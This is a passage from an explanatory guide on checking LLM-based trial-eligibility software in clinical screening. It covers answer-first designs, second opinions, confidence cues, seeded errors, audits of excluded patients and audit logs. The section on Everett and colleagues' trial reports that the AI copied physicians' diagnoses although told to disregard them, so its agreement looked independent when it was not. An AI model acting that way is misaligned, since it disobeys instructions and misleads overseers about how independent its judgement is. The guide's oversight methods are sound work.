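| Repeated the wrong advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |

The 16-point gain when the advice was wrong is very unlikely to be due to chance. The one-point loss when the advice was right could easily be due to chance, but the confidence interval also includes a true loss of about 12 points.

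Whether answering first is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. Taken at face value, these figures mean that answering first improves accuracy if the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time. If it actually lowers accuracy by 12 points when the AI is right, that threshold rises to about 43%.

Professionals doing familiar work showed a smaller effect. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who answered before seeing the AI's output were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw it from the start. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. These figures are imprecise, but they suggest that answering first helps only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time.

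The radiologists who answered first revised only 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Answering first can therefore replace over-reliance on the AI with under-reliance. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first did not take longer.

This suggests that screening sites should hide the software's determinations only on criteria where it often errs. In the invented validation at Ruth Adler's clinic, the software wrongly passed four of the ten patients who had recently taken steroids, so a coordinator should check for recent steroid use before seeing the software's determination. It made no errors on age, so hiding that determination would gain nothing. The software no longer saves time on criteria where its determinations are hidden.

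Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes other research in which forcing made automation bias worse. A coordinator in a hurry may enter a guess just to reveal the determination. The software could discourage this by also asking which page supports the first answer.

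### First opinion or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 US physicians. They worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI analysed each case first. In the other, physicians wrote their own answers first, then gave them to the AI with the case. The AI could then set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

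| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

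This is compatible with Yan's result. The AI did well on these cases and the researchers planted no errors, so an order that made physicians follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. The trial provides much less evidence about what happens when a determination is wrong. Second opinions still misled some physicians. They lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 12 of 146 cases, though they raised it in 52.

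The physicians also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues counted how often the AI's list included all three of a physician's diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases where the AI had already received the physician's answers, but in only 3% of cases where the AI had answered first. The AI had explicit instructions to disregard the physician's answers. Screening software should therefore produce and store its determination before the coordinator answers, and reveal it afterwards. Otherwise, the software may appear to confirm an answer that it has partly copied.

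Second opinions took about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the difference rose to 92 seconds and was unlikely to be due to chance.

Patients may prefer that physicians use AI as a second opinion, after making their own assessment. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about fictional consultations were wary of diagnostic AI, but not when the physician had formed an independent view first.

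### Advice that appears during the work

Software can also show suggestions while someone is still gathering information, so they cannot finish an independent judgement first. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested this with 13 family doctors in Spain. The doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant generated suggestions in every consultation, displaying them live in 140 and hiding them in the other 120.

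After statistical adjustment, doctors included the right diagnosis among their answers in 74.6% of consultations where the assistant's suggestions were visible and 62.3% where they were hidden. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where it was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. The adjusted difference of 17 points could be due to chance.

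Doctors thus made the same mistake as the AI in 40% of these cases without seeing its suggestion. A site that treated every shared error as automation bias would greatly overestimate the problem. It could get a better estimate by hiding the AI's determinations on a random set of files and comparing the results.

Consultations with visible suggestions took 10.7% longer. In the easiest quarter of cases, doctors were 7.7 points less accurate with the assistant than without it, although this comes from an exploratory analysis. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

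### Separate searches at a tumour board

Changing the order of judgement cannot help when the AI omits a patient or trial. Having staff and software search separately can reveal such omissions. In Fang and colleagues' evaluation of TrialGPT 2.0, described earlier, staff and software separately listed trials for 27 patients. A tumour board, a meeting where specialists discuss patients with cancer, then reviewed both lists and made 54 recommendations.

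| Who had found the trial | Final recommendations |
|---|---|
| TrialGPT 2.0 only | 37 (69%) |
| Both | 8 (15%) |
| Staff only | 9 (17%) |

Staff found only eight of the 45 recommended trials on the software's list, and the software found only eight of the 17 on the staff's list. A site that relied on either search alone would have missed suitable trials.

For three patients, staff identified all the recommended trials because the software had applied the criteria too literally. One of these trials was for patients with untreated lung cancer. The software excluded a patient who had received chemotherapy, but doctors had given it when they mistook the lung tumours for the spread of another cancer. The clinicians recognised that the lung cancer itself was effectively untreated.

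Separate searches take more work than checking a single list because staff do the full manual search and then review the software's suggestions, which came to 339 trials, or about 13 per patient. The joint review is also open to automation bias if reviewers know which suggestions came from the software. A screening site could limit the extra work by running separate searches for only a random share of its patients. Fang and colleagues did not follow patients through to enrolment, so the 69% measures the software's contribution to recommendations, not to recruitment.

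The researchers also tested whether the software helps clinicians judge trials they have already been given. Two clinicians assessed nine trials for each of 100 past patients, each using TrialGPT 2.0 for a different half. Their answers matched the reference answers in 94.0% of cases with the software and 94.2% without it, while the software alone matched in 89.0%. The comparison favours the clinicians, because the researchers used the clinicians' answers to help set the reference answers.

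With the software, the types of error clinicians made changed more than their overall accuracy did. They strongly recommended 14 trials for which the patient was clearly ineligible without the software and one with it. Using it also cut their decision time from 130 to 58 seconds per patient, not counting time spent reading the patient's notes.

### Cues that show where to look

A cue next to an eligibility determination can show a coordinator how closely to check it. Qazi and colleagues tested such cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numerical rating and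 a traffic light for each recommendation.

Three language models supplied the ratings. According to the trial's registration, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them had also given the advice. The light was red if the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). If all of the gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points per flawed case. However, the overall score combines resisting wrong advice with accepting right advice, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The physicians also saw both cues together, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

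Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect, because the rating models would not necessarily make the same mistakes themselves. Screening software makes its own errors, and other models may share them.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 eligibility determinations, of which 100 are wrong. Three models rate each one, and the light is green only if all three approve. Each model approves 95% of correct determinations and 20% of wrong ones. The table compares models that make mistakes independently with models that all approve the same 30 errors.

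| | Independent mistakes | 30 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right determinations with a green light | 772 | 772 |
| Wrong determinations with a green light | 1 | 31 |
| Share of green lights that are wrong | About 0.1% | About 4% |

A coordinator who skipped every determination with a green light would miss one error in the first case and 31 in the second. Even with shared errors, the cues would save time. The coordinator would check the other 197 determinations and could find 69 errors. At two minutes a check, that is about six minutes per error found, compared with 20 minutes if the coordinator checked everything.

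Models from different companies can still make the same error if they receive the same incomplete input. In Ruth's washout example, a discharge letter contradicted the clinic letter that the software cited. If the software passes only the clinic letter to the models, all of them will probably approve the wrong determination. A site could reduce this risk by giving at least one rater the full record. It should also check some green determinations by hand to find out how often they are wrong on each criterion.

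### Opening the source and signing off

The next check is to open the original document. Doing this for every criterion would take too long, so a site needs a rule. A reasonable one is to open the source when no later test would reveal an error and the determination either depends on something being absent or could have changed since the cited date. In Ruth's trial, this applies to steroids and azithromycin. The cited page alone can mislead, so the clinic's one-page list already specifies which part of the record to search for each. The coordinator should update both searches on the day of randomisation. For age and FEV1, checking the citation is enough, because a date of birth does not change and staff will repeat the spirometry.

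One search can cover both drugs, because the same letters and prescriptions mention them. If each search takes 15 minutes, searching the records of the 135 out of 1,000 patients whom the software passed in the earlier example would take about 34 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000. The coordinator can save more time by comparing the FEV1 with its limits first and skipping the search for patients who fail.

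Wójcik and colleagues recommend that a coordinator check each patient against the source documents before adding the patient to the screening log, the site's list of patients under consideration. They suggest a required sign-off field in the software. A person must sign, because a site cannot delegate trial tasks to software.

A coordinator can easily tick a box marked "source checked" without looking at the source. A field for the date of the latest document searched is harder to complete without opening the record, and it gives the investigator a date to verify. Software can also log which pages a coordinator opened, although this does not prove that anyone read them.

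At the final sign-off, the investigator should record the eligibility decision, the date, the criteria they checked personally and the documents they used. If they disagree with the software or the coordinator, they should also record why. An investigator who rechecks three of 35 criteria should name those three, so that nobody later assumes from the signature that they rechecked all 35.

### Tracking overrides by criterion

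Once the tool is in use, a site can compare how often staff override it on each criterion with its error rate on that criterion in validation. At Ruth's clinic, the software was wrong about steroids in five of 60 validation charts. At that rate, it would make 25 errors in 300 live cases, though the validation sample was small and the range is about 11 to 54. If staff overrode it only three times, either the tool would be doing much better than expected or staff would be missing most of its errors.

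A sudden rise in overrides can mean that the model, the prompt or the layout of the hospital's records has changed. The site should count overrides of "met" and "not met" separately, because the total can stay level when one rises and the other falls.

Someone also has to check a sample of the overrides to see whether they were right. Otherwise, a manager who wants to see vigilance may encourage staff to override the tool more often, whether or not the overrides are correct. Wójcik and colleagues recommend that studies of these tools report the share of outputs that staff reject, together with wrong inclusions, wrong exclusions and the extra time spent checking.

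### Seeded errors in live work

Overrides show which errors staff caught but not how many they missed. To estimate the missed errors, a site can seed deliberate errors among the real determinations. A coordinator who reviews 200 determinations a week could receive four seeded errors a week, or 100 in 25 weeks. Unlike a competency test, this measures how well staff check determinations under normal pressure.

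If the coordinator catches a share *d* of the seeded errors and corrects *c* real ones, the number of real errors they missed is roughly:

missed errors = c × (1 − d) ÷ d

If the coordinator catches 80 of 100 seeded errors and corrects 20 real ones, the estimated number of missed real errors is 20 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or five. With 100 seeds, the 95% interval for *d* is 71% to 87%, so the plausible number missed is about three to eight.

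The estimate assumes that seeded and real errors are equally hard to catch. A seeded FEV1 of 820% would test only whether the coordinator notices absurd numbers. The site should seed copies of mistakes the software made during validation, including missing warnings and outdated citations.

Seeded errors must never affect a patient. The software should reveal each one and restore the original determination as soon as the coordinator has answered, and it should not enter the patient in the screening log before then. Staff should know that the site uses seeded errors, but not where they are. The practice may also keep staff vigilant, because students in the life-support experiment checked more after seeing an aid fail.

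### Sampling the patients the AI excluded

When the software filters patients, none of these checks covers the patients it rejects. A site can look for wrong exclusions by reading a random sample of rejected files.

Suppose the software has excluded 9,000 patients, and a reviewer reads 300 of the files without finding anyone eligible. If a share *p* of all exclusions were wrong, the chance of finding none in 300 files would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

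p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

An upper bound of 1% would still allow for as many as 90 eligible patients among the 9,000. At nine minutes per file, the reviewer would need 45 hours to check the 300 files behind that estimate. Lowering the bound to ten patients would require checking about 2,300 files, which would take about 350 hours, and finding no eligible patients. If the reviewer found one eligible patient among the 300, the upper bound would rise to about 140.

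The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every eligible patient. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of them, finding none gives a bound of about 110 instead of 90. Reviewers should therefore judge these files without seeing the software's reasons for rejecting them, which they might otherwise accept.

A site can use the time better by reading more of the files most likely to contain mistakes. In the earlier example of a trial with 30 criteria, each judged correctly 98% of the time, about 73% of wrongly rejected patients would have exactly one wrong determination. The best files to check are therefore those of patients who failed a single criterion, especially if the site has listed that criterion as one to trust less. Suppose 900 of the 9,000 failed only one. If the reviewer read 300 of those files and found no eligible patients, the upper bound for that group would be about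 seven eligible patients. Some of the sample should still come from the other 8,100, because this result doesn't apply to them.

European data protection law may also matter, because it restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Wójcik and colleagues point out that if nobody sees the patients a model excludes, no human has made a decision about them. They add that courts have not settled whether missing a trial is a significant enough effect. Auditing 300 files still leaves the other 8,700 patients without a human decision.

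A site should decide before the audit which results would lead it to change or withdraw the tool, because someone who sets the limits after seeing the results can always choose ones that the tool meets. Wójcik and colleagues also recommend setting limits before a pilot, which should run alongside the existing process so that the AI's mistakes do not affect the trial.

### What an inspector must be able to reconstruct

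An inspector may ask about a decision long after the site has replaced the model that influenced it. Wójcik and colleagues say the site should then be able to show which version of the model produced the output, what data the model used, what the output was, who reviewed it and what they decided. The records should also show whether anyone changed or rejected the output, and what entered the trial's documents.

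The site has to save the software's output in a log, because a generative model may not return the same output if it is run again. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 gave different physicians different suggestions for the same case. Fang and colleagues recorded the versions of the code, prompt and model, the settings, and the list of trials available on the day of each search.

If a coordinator caught the azithromycin error in Ruth's file, the log might contain the entry below, which also includes details the other checks need, such as the coordinator's first answer.

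| What to log | Example |
|---|---|
| Software | Model, prompt and code versions, with settings |
| Protocol | Version number and exact wording of the criterion |
| Input | Clinic letter of 14 April; discharge letter not included |
| Output | "Met", with the full rationale, citation, any cue and the time |
| Coordinator's first answer | "Not met", entered before the determination appeared |
| Documents opened | Clinic letter and discharge letter |
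| Coordinator's decision | Override to "not met" because the last dose was on 12 May, with name and time |
| Investigator's decision | Not eligible on 1 June; reassess from 12 June, with name and time |
| Trial documents | Entry in the screening log |

The input row shows that the mistake happened because the software never received the discharge letter, not because it misread the letter. The site can therefore correct the search step instead of changing the prompt or retraining the coordinator.

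Seeded errors should be clearly marked in the log and kept out of the trial's own documents. The log also contains health data, so the site needs to know where the vendor stores it, for how long and who can see it. Wójcik and colleagues advise sites to settle these terms before using a tool that a sponsor has chosen, because the site may not control whether it can export the logs.

The same entries are needed for patients the software rejects. Without them, a reviewer who finds an eligible patient in the audit sample cannot tell which criterion caused the exclusion or find other patients affected by the same fault.
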